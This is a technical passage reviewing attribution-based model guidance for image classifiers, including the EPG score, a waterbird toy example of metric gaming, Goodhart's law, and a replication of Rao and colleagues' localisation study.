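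At any moment, the maximum term has a gradient for just two locations, the highest inside and the highest outside. Yang and colleagues combine it with a term that compares averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\sum_p (1 - M_p) A_p}{\sum_p (1 - M_p)} - \frac{\sum_p M_p A_p}{\sum_p M_p} + \Delta_1 \right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMC}} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\max}$$

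The mean term alone would not be enough. With negative values set to zero, the six-pixel map averages 2 inside the box and 4/3 outside, which satisfies the mean term at a margin of zero even though the peak is outside the box.

A margin loss is defined even when the map is zero everywhere, whereas the EPG is not. But it depends on the map's scale. Doubling all six values would widen the gap between the peaks from 1 to 2 but leave the pointing game and the EPG unchanged. The margin loss also constrains the background less, because the maximum term falls to zero once the highest value inside the region exceeds the highest value outside it by the margin, even if most of the map's positive attribution lies outside the region.

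## How the score can rise while the model's evidence stays the same

The Energy loss acts on an attribution map, but guidance is meant to change what the classifier relies on. The inference is that if training leaves less attribution outside the mask, the model depends less on the background. Ross and colleagues made this inference conditional on faithful explanations, and for a localisation loss the condition has several parts. The map has to show every way the background affects the output, including evidence against a class. High values have to mark where the evidence came from. The mask has to contain the object and no shortcut, and whatever holds for the training images has to hold for new ones. If any of these conditions fails, the EPG can rise while the model keeps using the same evidence.

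*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the map matches the annotator's box but the model relies on features outside it, so the IoU is perfect and the explanation is wrong. Guidance keeps the attribution method fixed, so the map can move into the box only if the network changes, but the network can change in this way without changing any of its predictions.

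### Two formulas for one waterbird classifier

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its training photographs show waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. Rao and colleagues used a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds-100, in which birds and backgrounds match in the training and validation images but not in the test images. The classifier in this example is invented and much simpler than a real network. Its input consists of three numbers. *Bird* is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and it lies inside the mask. *Water* and *land* lie outside the mask, and each is 1 if the background shows it and 0 if not. The logit for "waterbird" is

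$$f = \text{bird} + \text{water}$$

Every image has either water or land behind the bird, so water = 1 − land, and the same logit can be written as

$$f = \text{bird} + 1 - \text{land}$$

The two formulas give the same output for every photograph. That output depends on the background as much as on the bird. A waterbird on land and a landbird on water both get a logit of 1, so neither formula can distinguish them.

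However, their attribution maps differ. For a waterbird over water, Input times Gradient with the first formula gives the bird and the water an attribution of 1 × 1 = 1 each. Half of the positive attribution lies inside the mask, so the EPG is 0.5. In the second formula, the water has no weight, and the land has an attribution of 0 × (−1) = 0 because there is no land in the picture. The background's contribution is now in the constant 1, which receives no attribution because it has no location in the image. All the positive attribution is therefore on the bird, and the EPG is 1. For a waterbird over land, the second formula would give the land an attribution of −1, which doesn't affect the EPG because only positive values count.

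The table adds a third logit, 2 × bird, which ignores the background and is the one that guidance is meant to produce.

| | bird + water | bird + 1 − land | 2 × bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, waterbird on water (training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logit, landbird on land (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, waterbird on land (test only) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit, landbird on water (test only) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EPG, waterbird on water | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
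| RRR\*, waterbird on water | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared background gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

RRR\* also penalises negative attribution, but this does not help here if training applies the penalty only to the true class. Waterbirds appear only over water in the training images, so when the map is for a waterbird, the image contains no land and the land's attribution is zero. A waterbird on land would raise the penalty to 1, but neither the training set nor the validation set contains one.

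A penalty on the raw input gradient does detect the rewriting. The gradient with respect to land is −1 whether or not the picture contains land, so moving the dependence from water to land does not lower the penalty. Ross and colleagues observed this property in a test on newsgroup posts, where gradients also picked out words that were absent from a post but would have changed the prediction if added. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes these words, since an absent word has the value zero. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, note that attributions in general cannot explain that a model predicts a class because certain features are missing. In the rewritten classifier, the absence of land is half of the reason for the answer "waterbird".

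Integrated Gradients does no better with an all-zero baseline. Its attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the image and for the baseline. The rewritten classifier already outputs 1 for the all-zero baseline, which has neither water nor land, so subtracting that output removes the background's contribution. If the baseline is instead an empty landscape with land in it, both formulas have an EPG of 0.5, because changing land to water adds 1 to either logit.

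The digit classifier that Wang and Wang altered is a published example of the same effect. Undoing their change to the corner pixel would raise the classifier's pointing game score from 0% to 100% without changing any of its predictions.

### Background evidence inside the mask

In the waterbird example, the map records the network's arithmetic correctly, but the score discards the relevant part. When guidance acts on a late layer, the locations on the map can also be misleading, because each cell in a late feature map summarises a large region, which in a deep network is often the whole photograph. Suppose early layers detect the water and later layers carry this information into the cell over the bird. That cell now contributes 2, with 1 from the bird and 1 from the water, while the cells around it contribute nothing, so the EPG at this layer is 1. When the map is enlarged to the size of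 the photograph, it covers only the bird, even though half of the evidence came from the water.

One check is to measure localisation at the input. The maps of Rao and colleagues' B-cos network improved there too, so the gain was not confined to the last layers. However, an input-level map can still miss evidence, as the waterbird example shows.

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) trains a gate that weights locations in the feature map, then uses a different check, recomputing Grad-CAM without the gradient that passes through the gate. The localisation score of a ResNet-50 hardly changed (0.715 to 0.712), but that of Swin-T, a transformer, fell to 0.256, below its score after ordinary training. Swin-T's good map was therefore not evidence that its features had changed.

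A shortcut can also lie inside the mask from the start, like the rider's legs in the box around a bicycle. A tight outline would exclude the legs, but no mask can separate a shortcut such as scale from the legitimate evidence, because scale affects every pixel of the object. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible example in ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Half of the non-cancerous images contain a colourful patch, which the masks mark. The images with patches are also consistently at a smaller scale, and Heo and colleagues suspect that this makes them easier to classify even for a model that ignores the patch.

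### What gradients miss between the training images

The raw gradient penalty detects the rewritten waterbird formula because that formula is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Real networks are not linear. Suppose a background score runs from 0 for land to 1 for water, and the network's water detector outputs 0 for scores below 0.4 and 1 for scores above 0.6. All the training photographs have scores near 0 or 1, where the detector's output is constant, so the gradient with respect to the background is zero on every one of them, and so is any penalty on that gradient. Replacing land with water still raises the logit by 1.

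Heo and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically for a function of two inputs, the second of which is a shortcut. They modelled the function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves and surfaces, and assumed that the gradient penalty had worked perfectly, so that the gradient in the shortcut direction was exactly zero at every training point. Their first theorem states that changing the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the output by at least

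$$f(\mathbf{x} + [0, \delta]^T) - f(\mathbf{x}) \;\geq\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2 x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the order of". The important factor is $\alpha/\beta$, which measures how quickly the function is allowed to vary, so making the bound small requires restricting the model to very smooth functions. In principle, one could smooth the function only along the shortcut direction, but a neural network has no separate setting for each direction, so the smoothing also limits how well it can use the relevant input.

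The theorem concerns Gaussian processes, so Heo and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional data. With the gradient penalty and no smoothing, the class boundary ran parallel to the shortcut axis at each training point but curved between them. It became straight only after strong smoothing.

They did not analyse the Energy loss, but it cannot offer a stronger guarantee here. With Input times Gradient, a zero gradient outside the mask is enough to minimise the loss, as are many nonzero gradients. Any function that avoids the gradient penalty in this way therefore also avoids the Energy loss, as long as it uses something inside the mask.

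The Energy loss does avoid another weakness of gradient penalties, which a network can satisfy by becoming less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues measured this on Decoy-MNIST, where half of each image is a handwritten digit and the other half is a coloured decoy that reveals the label. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. The EPG depends on a ratio, so shrinking both gradients by the same factor would not improve it.

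As an alternative, Heo and colleagues change the irrelevant pixels during training and require the prediction to stay correct:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(\mathbf{x}^{(n)}), y^{(n)}\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(\mathbf{x}^{(n)} + \epsilon \odot \mathbf{m}^{(n)}), y^{(n)}\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\mathbf{m}$ marks the irrelevant pixels, $\kappa$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$, and $\alpha$ is a weight unrelated to the one in the theorem. If the changes are large enough to turn water into land, this objective penalises both waterbird formulas and the detector with the constant stretches, because it tests the output itself. Ross and colleagues decided against simulated changes because someone has to define sensible ones for each type of data. In return for that work, Heo and colleagues obtain an upper bound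 on how much the shortcut can affect the output. The bound tightens as training covers more of the possible inputs.

Finding the worst change is difficult when there are many irrelevant pixels, and averaging over random noise is a weak substitute. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model with $D$ irrelevant inputs, each an exact copy of the label, and one relevant input with noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise gives the relevant input a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, this weight is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs and 0.01 for 990, and a photograph's background can have many thousands of pixels.

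Combining the two approaches worked best. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group of test images, which is the worst digit for Decoy-MNIST and the worst combination of diagnosis and patch for ISIC. In the Decoy-MNIST test images, the decoy matches a different, randomly chosen digit.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 60.2 |
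| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty improved on ordinary training in both cases, so it can be useful despite the theoretical limit. But because of that limit, a gradient of zero on the training images does not prove that the model ignores the shortcut.

### Goodhart's law and circular evaluation

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed what is now called Goodhart's law in 1975 to explain why monetary indicators had stopped tracking inflation after central banks adopted them as targets. It is now usually quoted in Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) consider deep learning especially vulnerable to this problem because training a network means optimising a measure. The waterbird example fits a type of failure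 called causal Goodhart, from an earlier classification they cite, in which the measure and the goal occur together but the measure does not cause the goal. Among classifiers not trained on their maps, a high EPG may well be a sign that the model uses the object, but raising the EPG directly can break that connection.

Rao and colleagues use the EPG both as a loss and as a test score. They compute the test score on new photographs, so a high value shows that the change in the maps carries over to images outside the training set, but not that the maps are still as informative about the model as they were before training. The rewritten waterbird classifier would also score 1 on new photographs of waterbirds over water. IoU adds little independent support because it comes from the same map. Rao and colleagues also report classification results, including accuracy on birds with the wrong background,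 and these don't depend on a map. A more recent paper states the conclusion about localisation scores in its title, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026).

There is some evidence that explanation scores become less informative as developers use them. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied systems from the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and selects the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores measure overlap with answers and sentences chosen by people. These scores correlated poorly with human ratings of explanation quality, and they became less informative the more often developers used them. Schuff and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that reverses the waterbird example. If an explanation stays the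 same but the system behind it is replaced with one that works differently, the explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful.

Switching from localisation scores to faithfulness scores does not necessarily solve the problem. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined two faithfulness scores for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency measures how well the highlighted words alone maintain that confidence. Both tests feed the model fragments unlike ordinary text, so Hsia and colleagues added a second network that distinguishes complete texts from fragments. They sent complete texts to the original model as usual and gave fragments whatever confidence would produce the best score.

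Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same, but the scores rose. On movie reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights, while the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, stayed at 92.4. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, comprehensiveness rose from 0.03 to 0.73 for Integrated Gradients. With the added network, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 on the movie reviews, compared with 0.38 for the best genuine method without it.

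Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a benchmark designed to expose explanations that merely encode the predicted label. It uses a separate evaluator model to predict the correct label from the highlighted words. They highlighted the words most typical of whichever label the classifier had predicted. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier, which was close enough to escape detection by their criterion. Researchers have also built models whose attribution maps mislead while their predictions stay the same.

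Hsia and colleagues built their exploit deliberately, and ordinary training may never produce anything like it. But in both their exploit and the waterbird example, the score depends on how the model treats inputs that never occur in practice, so it can change while the model's behaviour on real inputs stays the same.

Zhou and Shah view optimising a metric more favourably. They argue that if researchers believe comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure an explanation's quality, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. They did this for a classifier of movie reviews, ranking the words step by step and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The result had a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods they tested.

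Zhou and Shah then looked for signs of Goodhart's law by scoring the same explanations on measures that the search had not used. On average, changing the prediction required deleting 25.2% of the words with their method and 28.1% with LIME (lower is better). LIME did better on the correlation between a word's rank and the effect of deleting it alone (0.527 against 0.438). Zhou and Shah also trained models on reviews with random labels and added words that indicated the label, so they knew which words a successful model had to use. Their method found single added words perfectly and did about as well as its competitors on harder cases. They conclude that the evidence largely dispels the worry about overfitting to the metric. Hsia and colleagues also do not regard honest optimisation of a good benchmark as gaming, and they point out that lowering the error on ImageNet required real progress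 in computer vision.

This defence only partly applies to model guidance. Zhou and Shah search for an explanation of a fixed model, and the scores they optimise measure changes in the model's output, so an explanation scores high only if it identifies words that affect that output. Guidance changes the model while using a fixed explanation method, and the EPG formula doesn't include the model's output. The requirement to confirm any gain with measures not used in training still applies.

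*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for image classifiers that searches for the regions that best support a prediction and penalises those outside the mask. Chen and colleagues then computed pointing game scores with two attribution methods that they had not used in training. One was RISE, which records how the output changes when random parts of the image are hidden, and the other was gradient-based. The scores were higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in five of six comparisons. The gains were clearest for a ResNet-101, where the score with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, rose from 37.90% to 48.91%. The exception was CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, where the gradient-based score fell slightly, from 33.53% to 32.87%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be specific to one attribution method, although Chen and colleagues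 add that agreement between maps and masks does not prove that the model relies on the object.

In the waterbird example, Grad-CAM would miss the model's dependence on the background if the logit were rewritten from bird + water to bird + 1 − land, because the feature map for land is empty when the image has no land. RISE would also miss it if it hides the water behind a blank area that counts as neither water nor land. Blanking out the background lowers bird + water from 2 to 1 but leaves bird + 1 − land at 2, so the second version appears not to need the water. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats such tests as imperfect because they create inputs unlike the model's training data. Replacing the water with land lowers both logits to 1, which makes the dependence obvious.

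### Replies in defence of guidance

Unlike switching to a more flattering explanation method, such as an edge detector, guidance changes the model itself. With a fixed method, the map for a given image can improve only if the network's weights change. In the waterbird example, the weight on water goes from 1 to 0, the weight on land from 0 to −1, and the constant from 0 to 1. These changes cancel out on every photograph with one background or the other, so a better map shows that the weights have changed but not that the model uses different evidence.

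Defenders can also point out that the classification loss rules out empty solutions. A network could get a perfect EPG by treating anything inside the box as evidence for every class, but it would then label the images badly. The classification loss does not penalise the rewriting, however, because all three logits in the first table give the same outputs on the training images. With the Energy loss added, the total loss for a waterbird image is lower for bird + 1 − land than for bird + water by half the guidance weight. The reduction is the same for 2 × bird, so the training objective does not distinguish between it and bird + 1 − land.

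The course of training determines which of the two a network approaches. Suppose guidance has removed the weight on water and keeps it at zero. The logits of the two kinds of bird are now 1 apart instead of 2, and training on the classification loss pushes them back towards the original difference. Photographs of waterbirds raise the weight on bird, and photographs of landbirds lower the weight on land. If both kinds are equally common and equally well classified, the two weights move by the same amount, bird to 1.5 and land to −0.5. Replacing water with land then lowers the logit by 0.5, where it used to lower it by 1. Guidance has halved the dependence on the background, but the EPG is 1, as if the dependence had disappeared. This calculation shows that a network can score perfectly while still depending on the background, but it does not predict how large the remaining dependence will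 be in real networks, which are far more complicated.

A third reply concerns exact attributions. Rao and colleagues describe the maps of B-cos networks as faithful by design, because the values add up to the logit. This does restrict the rewriting. If every part of the logit has to come from somewhere in the image, apart from a fixed bias, a network can't move the background's contribution into a constant that it learns for the purpose. But it can use a feature that is present in every image. All the training photographs show a bird of some kind, so let *any bird* be a feature inside the box that always equals 1:

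$$f = \text{bird} + \text{any bird} - \text{land}$$

This logit gives the same four outputs as the original. For a waterbird over water, the attributions are 1 and 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, so they sum to the logit's value of 2 and the EPG is 1. B-cos training favours weights that resemble patterns in the images of a class, which may make such a solution less likely, but having attributions that sum exactly to the logit does not by itself rule it out.

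Exact maps do contain the missing information, but the usual losses don't use it. In a photograph of a landbird on land, the map for the absent class "waterbird" has a value of −1 on the land. The Energy loss would ignore this value because it is negative, and guidance normally computes maps only for classes that are present. RRR\* applied to the absent class, with the box around the bird as the mask, would give a penalty of 1. For 2 × bird, the same map is zero everywhere, so the penalty would be 0. Guidance could therefore fix this particular problem by using signed attributions for all classes, but this would require more maps per image.

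*Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests a more practical defence: if training on an attribution map steers a model away from a known shortcut, that is evidence that the map was connected to the model's behaviour. The rewritten waterbird classifier fails this test because its outputs for waterbirds on land are no better than before, whereas a classifier that had moved to 2 × bird would pass. The test requires images in which the shortcut and the object point to different labels. Experiments with planted shortcuts have found both real improvements and mismatches between the map and the model's behaviour.

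## Benchmark results on everyday photographs and their replication

PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014 contain everyday photographs without deliberately added shortcuts. A photograph can have several labels, and context often helps to predict them. For example, a rider makes a bicycle more likely. Rao and colleagues ran most of their 2023 experiments on these datasets because earlier researchers had tested guidance mainly on simple or artificial images. VOC has 20 classes and 2,501 training images, and COCO has 80 classes and 73,872 training images.

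### Training and comparing the networks

The study uses three variants of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, each with its own attribution method. The standard version uses Input times Gradient, the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN uses Integrated Gradients, and the B-cos version uses its built-in contribution maps. The study also uses a fourth method, Grad-CAM. Every network started from weights trained on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues first trained it on labels alone, for 300 passes through VOC or 60 through COCO. As the baseline, they kept the checkpoint (a saved state of the network) with the best F1 score on validation images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that the model predicts. They then trained the baseline for another 50 passes on VOC or 10 on COCO with a localisation loss added.

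The study's 480 guided models come from four pairings of network and attribution method, two datasets, five layers, four losses and three guidance weights. This number somewhat overstates their variety, because at the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM differs from Input times Gradient essentially only in setting negative values to zero, and the EPG discards negative values anyway. Rao and colleagues therefore got very similar results with the two methods and attribute the remaining differences to randomness in training.

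With two goals, there is often no single best model. Suppose that checkpoint A has an F1 of 80% and an EPG of 60%, B has 78% and 70%, and C has 77% and 65%. B is better than C on both scores, so there is no reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how much classification performance the user will give up for better localisation. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model matches or beats on every score. Rao and colleagues computed a Pareto front for each combination of network, attribution method, layer and loss, using F1, EPG and IoU on validation images. They then evaluated every model on the front with the test images.

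Comparing whole fronts also helps separate the effect of each loss from the effect of its guidance weight. The four losses differ greatly in size, so a weight of 0.001 has a different effect with each. With only one model per loss, a difference between two models might only mean that one loss had the stronger setting. That explanation is unlikely if the front for one loss lies above the front for another along its whole length, at least within the range of weights tested.

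Comparisons with the baseline are less fair. On VOC, a front can draw on up to 150 checkpoints (three weights times 50 passes), but the baseline is a single point. A guided model's small lead over the baseline may therefore come partly from this larger selection.

### Each loss does best on the score it resembles

The Energy loss had the best front for EPG against F1 with all three networks, on both datasets, and at both the input and the final layer. Two other B-cos networks, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, gave the same result. The $L_1$ loss was best for IoU against F1, with few exceptions. Replacing F1 with mean average precision, which does not depend on a single cut-off for accepting a label, led to the same conclusions.

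This pattern follows from the formulas. The $L_1$ loss rewards a map that fills the box evenly, and such a map also has a perfect IoU. A single bright pixel in a three-pixel box satisfies the Energy loss but has an IoU of only 1/3. In the examples that Rao and colleagues show, the Energy loss and RRR\* likewise produce sparse maps, while $L_1$ produces smooth ones that cover the box. The per-pixel cross-entropy loss hardly changes the maps.

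The ranking of losses therefore depends on which score a reader cares about, and Rao and colleagues accept that either loss could be the right choice for a given use. They also favour the Energy loss because it tolerates badly drawn boxes and focuses on the object within the box. Both properties are more informative than its lead on EPG, because EPG is the quantity that the loss directly trains the model to maximise.

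The differences between networks were large. These are results on VOC with guidance at the input layer:

| Network | EPG (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| Standard | 55.8 | 69.0 |

The table gives the highest EPG that the standard network and the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN each reached, and both lost far more F1 than the B-cos network in reaching it. The B-cos network also had the highest scores before guidance. Each network has its own attribution method, so the table compares pairs of network and method. It cannot show whether the B-cos network relies more on objects or has maps that are easier to train.

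A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same value and so carries no information, provides a baseline for these scores. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) used the same ratio as the EPG, under another name, and found that a uniform map scored an average of 32.2% on VOC 2007. The standard network scored about 24 points higher than this and the B-cos network about 40 points higher, but the comparison is approximate because the 32.2% average covers the whole collection rather than the test images alone.

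Guidance at the final layer improved EPG and IoU for all three networks. At the input layer, IoU rose noticeably only for B-cos. The other two networks' input maps are very noisy, which Rao and colleagues suggest makes them hard to optimise.

### Effects on classification

In most configurations, models with better localisation had a lower F1. The $\mathcal{X}$-DNN was the clearest exception. One guided model gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1 over the baseline, and another gained 11.9 points of IoU and 1.4 points of F1. Some standard networks with guidance at the final layer also improved in both localisation and F1.

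Rao and colleagues explain why accuracy need not rise on such data. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, so riders accompany bicycles in both, and a network that stops using the rider loses useful evidence. By this reasoning, successful guidance should lower F1 slightly. However, a localisation loss that merely interfered with learning the labels would also lower F1, so the drop alone cannot confirm that the network has stopped using context.

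The gains in F1 are also hard to interpret because the guided networks trained for up to 50 more passes than the baseline, which is the checkpoint from before the second stage. Some of the 1.4 points could come from this extra training. A control network trained for the same extra passes without the localisation loss would separate the two effects.

### Fewer and rougher boxes

Drawing boxes takes time, especially when only an expert can recognise the object. Rao and colleagues therefore guided B-cos networks with boxes for only a fraction of the training images. With 1% of VOC, which is 25 photographs, EPG rose by up to 23.0 points, with a 0.3-point drop in F1. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Annotating 10% of the images gave results close to those from annotating all of them.

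The EPG gain is surprisingly large for a network guided by 25 annotated photographs covering 20 classes. Since the gain appears on thousands of test images, the network cannot simply have memorised where the objects were in those photographs. It probably learned something more general, such as giving less weight to surroundings. Alternatively, the maps may merely have moved towards the centre of the image. In *READ* (2026), which evaluates attribution methods for video, a control map that always marks the centre achieves substantial localisation scores. Comparing guided networks with such a map, or testing them only on photographs with the object near the edge, would show how much of the gain comes from this shift.

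To test rough boxes, Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% but kept the original boxes for evaluation. Networks trained with the Energy loss were almost unaffected, even at 50%. With the $L_1$ loss, both EPG and IoU got markedly worse as the boxes grew. Rao and colleagues saw the same contrast when they guided the standard network and the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN at the final layer.

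The formulas also predict this result, since only the $L_1$ loss requires attribution on the extra strip of background. But an enlarged box still contains the whole object, so the experiment covers only one kind of annotation error. If a box is too small or in the wrong place, the Energy loss penalises attribution on parts of the object, and the experiment does not show how well training would cope with that.

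### Attribution on the object within the box

A box around a bicycle contains a good deal of wall, road and rider. To measure how much of the attribution inside a box lies on the object, Rao and colleagues used segmentation masks, which trace the outline of each object and exist for some of the VOC test images. Call the box $M$, the area within the outline $S$, and the positive attribution $A^+$. Their on-object score, which Sauter and colleagues' replication calls SegEPG, is

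$$\mathrm{SegEPG} = \frac{\sum_p S_p A^+_p}{\sum_p M_p A^+_p}$$

The score excludes everything outside the box. Training with the Energy loss gave higher scores than training with $L_1$ for every network and at both layers tested.

This is better evidence than a high EPG because the score was not a training target. The networks never received an outline during training, and a network could have reached a perfect EPG with all its attribution on the road between a bicycle's wheels. If the attribution falls on the bicycle instead, that must result from the classification loss or the network's earlier training, which makes it more plausible that the map marks features that help the network name the object.

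The $L_1$ loss pushes attribution onto the background inside the box, so part of the difference between the two losses may be due to this fault in $L_1$ rather than a benefit of the Energy loss. Comparing the guided network with the unguided one is a better way to judge whether guidance improves the focus on objects. Like the EPG, the score does not measure any dependence that is missing from the attribution map.

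### The replication

Sauter and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They had the original code for most experiments but limited computing time, so they used only COCO for the main comparisons. They trained 18 of the 480 guided models and used the middle value where Rao and colleagues had tried several settings without naming the best one. They ran each experiment once and call their results indicative rather than conclusive.

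| Finding in the original study | Result of the replication |
|---|---|
| The Energy loss gives the best trade-off between EPG and F1 | Held |
| $L_1$ gives the best trade-off between IoU and F1 | Could not be tested |
| The Energy loss puts more of the attribution in the box on the object than $L_1$ does | Held |
| B-cos networks have the highest EPG at the input layer and gain the most | Held |
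| Guidance at the final layer improves every network | Held for the Energy loss and $L_1$, but not for RRR\* |
| Guidance can raise F1 as well as localisation | Held only for B-cos networks |
| A small share of annotated images is enough | Held, with gains of a different size |
| The Energy loss tolerates enlarged boxes | Held |

The replicators could not compute IoU as in the original because its threshold came from a set of held-out images, and the published code included neither the threshold nor the images. Their summary marks the $L_1$ finding as not reproduced because this material was missing, not because they found a contrary result. The per-pixel cross-entropy loss failed for the numerical reason described earlier. The replication supports the Energy loss on the EPG, but with these two gaps it provides little evidence on whether the $L_1$ loss is better on IoU.

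The most interesting disagreement is over which networks gained both F1 and localisation. In the original study, these were the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN and the standard ResNet. In the replication, they were B-cos networks, most of which beat their baseline on both scores. If guidance improved classification through some property of a network, the same networks should have benefited both times. The datasets differ in part, which may explain the change. Or the baselines may have been trained to different degrees, since a network that has not finished learning the labels will gain F1 from any further training. Sauter and colleagues had to guess some baseline settings, including the batch size.

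Networks trained with RRR\* at the final layer either did worse than the baseline or gained localisation only by losing F1. Annotating 10% of COCO raised EPG and lowered F1 by more than the trend across annotation levels suggested. With enlarged boxes, the losses differed at least as much as in the original. Networks trained with $L_1$ fell below the baseline on both EPG and F1 when the boxes were 25% too large, while the Energy loss still improved localisation at 50%.

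### Object size and the EPG

Sauter and colleagues also question the score. For a guided B-cos network on COCO, an image's EPG correlated at 0.82 with the number of pixels in its boxes. Images with larger objects therefore tend to score higher, and a dataset's average depends heavily on object size.

Some of this correlation is built into the definition. For a uniform map, the EPG equals the share of the image that the box covers, so the correlation with box size is exactly 1 although the map contains no information. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had noted the dependence in 2019. When boxes covered more than half of the image, all the attribution methods they tested approached a perfect score. They therefore also reported a version that divides the ratio by the box's share of the image:

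$$\mu_w = \mathrm{EPG} \cdot \frac{\text{image area}}{\text{box area}}$$

With this correction, a uniform map scores 1 for a box of any size. The correction can change which method scores higher. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation had 71.0% of its positive attribution inside the box, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation had 69.0%. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. After the correction, the two methods scored 1.64 and 1.70 respectively. However, small objects can dominate the average, because a perfect map scores 100 if the box covers 1% of the image but only 2 if it covers half.

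Sauter and colleagues divided by the square root of the box area instead, and the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.17. This result is specific to their network. Let $a$ be the box's share of the image. Apart from a constant factor, their correction gives a uniform map a score of $a/\sqrt{a} = \sqrt{a}$, which still favours large objects, and a perfect map a score of $1/\sqrt{a}$, which favours small ones. The correlation is low for maps somewhere between these extremes and would change as the maps improved.

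The bias matters less for the two studies' main comparisons, because the guided network and its baseline are scored on the same photographs with the same boxes. A higher average still means that more of the attribution moved into the boxes. The bias matters more when someone compares scores across datasets, or takes an EPG of 70% as a sign of good localisation without checking how large the objects are.

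*Restricting the Flow* (2020) identifies another weakness in measuring the share of attribution inside the box: a few pixels with extreme values can dominate the sum. Plain gradient maps scored best for a ResNet-50 on this measure. The paper therefore instead uses a measure equivalent to relevance rank accuracy, and excludes boxes that cover 33% of the image or more. Since the Energy loss tends to produce sparse maps, a high EPG after guidance may likewise depend on a few pixels.

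### Boxes or outlines

The EPG counts attribution anywhere in the box as correct, and SegEPG disregards attribution outside it. A map can therefore have a perfect EPG without touching the object, or a perfect SegEPG with most of its attribution far from the box. Sauter and colleagues propose a third version, X-SegEPG, which counts only attribution within the outline as correct and everything else as an error:

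$$\mathrm{X\text{-}SegEPG} = \frac{\sum_p S_p A^+_p}{\sum_p A^+_p}$$

In the six-pixel map from the first section, suppose that the outline contains the pixels with values 3 and 2 but not the third pixel of the box, which has the value 1. The stray pixel outside still has the value 4. The EPG is 6/10, SegEPG is 5/6 and X-SegEPG is 5/10. When the outline lies within the box, as here, X-SegEPG is the product of the other two scores, because the attribution inside the box cancels:

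$$\frac{6}{10} \cdot \frac{5}{6} = \frac{5}{10}$$

This makes X-SegEPG easy to interpret, because a map scores high only if most of its attribution is in the box and most of that is on the object. The metric is also the original EPG formula with an outline as the annotation mask.

Sauter and colleagues computed all three scores for their best B-cos network on 100 COCO photographs, each with a single label. The averages were 0.35 for EPG, 0.33 for SegEPG and 0.16 for X-SegEPG. They conclude that EPG and SegEPG are too optimistic. However, an object's outline is smaller than its box, so X-SegEPG cannot exceed EPG for any map. The drop from 0.35 to 0.16 would indicate a fault in the network only if it were larger than the drop for a uniform map on the same photographs.

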